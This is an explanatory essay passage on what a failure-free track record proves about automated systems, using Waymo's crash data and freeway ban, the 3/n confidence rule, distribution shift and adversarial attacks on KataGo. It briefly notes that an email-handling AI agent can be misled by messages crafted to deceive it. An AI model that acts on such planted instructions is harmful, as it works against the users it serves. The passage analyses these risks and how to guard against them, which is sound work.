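Driving is less like a game than office work is in one important respect, since a failed attempt can kill someone. Even so, Waymo, a driverless car service that belongs to Google's parent company, has a better safety record than human drivers. The company analyzed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

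Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and the figure depends on how well it matched its cars' routes and conditions with those of human drivers. But errors in the matching would have to be very large to account for the whole 82 percent reduction. This is strong evidence that a machine can earn trust without the advantages of a game. Waymo limited where its cars drive and collected a long record there, much as automatic emergency braking earned trust at a far narrower task.

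On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

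The closure doesn't contradict the good record, because almost all of the 270 million miles were driven in common situations. The average can be excellent even if the cars handle a rare situation badly.

### What a clean record guarantees

Suppose a system has gone through n trials without a failure. If each trial has the same probability of failure, p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

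(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate is below 0.3 percent. One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

By this rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a certain kind of crash to establish that it happens less than once in 100 million miles. That is slightly more than Waymo's whole analysis covers. For small samples, the exact formula gives a somewhat lower limit than 3/n, but the limit can still be high. If a model had done all 11 of Epoch's tasks perfectly, its failure rate on similar tasks could still have been as high as 24 percent.

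Independence is often the first condition to fail. All of a company's cars run similar software, so if one misreads a road closure, the next will probably misread it too, as several of Waymo's did. Suppose a company runs 1,000 trials in 20 locations, 50 at each, and all the trials at one location have the same outcome. The company has run only 20 independent trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

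### Rare events and opponents

The rule also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the trials. Suppose a car handles ordinary trips perfectly but always fails at one kind of road closure, which it meets once in 100,000 trips. A test of 10,000 trips has a 90 percent chance of including no such closure. If it includes none, the company would correctly put the failure rate below 0.03 percent, since the true rate is 0.001 percent.

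Now suppose that roadworks begin on the car's main route and one trip in 100 runs into a closure. The failure rate rises to 1 percent, more than thirty times the company's limit, although the car hasn't changed. This is a distribution shift. More trips of the original kind would have given little warning of it, because even a million of them would have included only about ten closures.

An opponent can cause such a shift on purpose. If KataGo had beaten professionals 1,000 times in a row, the rule would have put its failure rate against them below 0.3 percent, yet a program trained to attack it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo. Unlike professionals in ordinary play, the attacker steered every game toward the same weakness. An AI agent that handles a company's email has a similar problem, since anyone can send it a message designed to mislead it. Its record with honest email can't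 be used to set an upper limit on how often such messages will succeed.

Nobody has to rely on a model's past record in writing proofs, because the program Lean checks each proof before anyone uses it. A model that failed 99 times in 100 could therefore still be useful, and if an opponent misled it into writing a faulty proof, Lean would reject the proof. In driving, the check comes only after the car has acted.

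### What can support trust

A company can restrict a system to the conditions in which it has been reliable, so that its use resembles its trials. Waymo's cars kept their permission to drive on city streets because the freeway failures gave little reason to doubt their long record elsewhere. Epoch did something similar on a small scale when it automated simple charts and left the rest of the work to people. However, the restriction has to cover the conditions that matter, and city streets can have construction closures too.

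Testing on altered cases can reveal failures that would take too long to appear in ordinary use. HackAtari changed one feature of a game at a time, and a car company can set up road closures on a test track instead of waiting for its cars to encounter them. The 3/n rule then applies separately to each kind of situation. If a car gets through 300 varied closures without a failure, its failure rate at closures of that sort is below about 1 percent, however rare they are on the road. The tester still has to think of testing closures, just as CoinRun's designers would have had to think of moving the coin.

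Monitoring catches some failures that testers did not anticipate. At half a million rides a week, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 rides would happen about five times in the first week, with a 99 percent chance of happening at least once. A large fleet can reveal rare problems quickly, but it may also repeat them before anyone can react. The monitor should not depend only on the system's own confidence, since KataGo rated a win as almost certain until just before it lost the ring.

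Finally, a system needs a safe way to stop when something is wrong. This is easiest where its actions have no immediate effect. An office agent can leave an email as a draft for someone to read, and a company can make it ask before it deletes a file or pays a bill. Stopping is harder for a car on a freeway, because a stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous. The car has to detect the problem early enough to slow down and reach the shoulder, or to wait behind the highway patrol.
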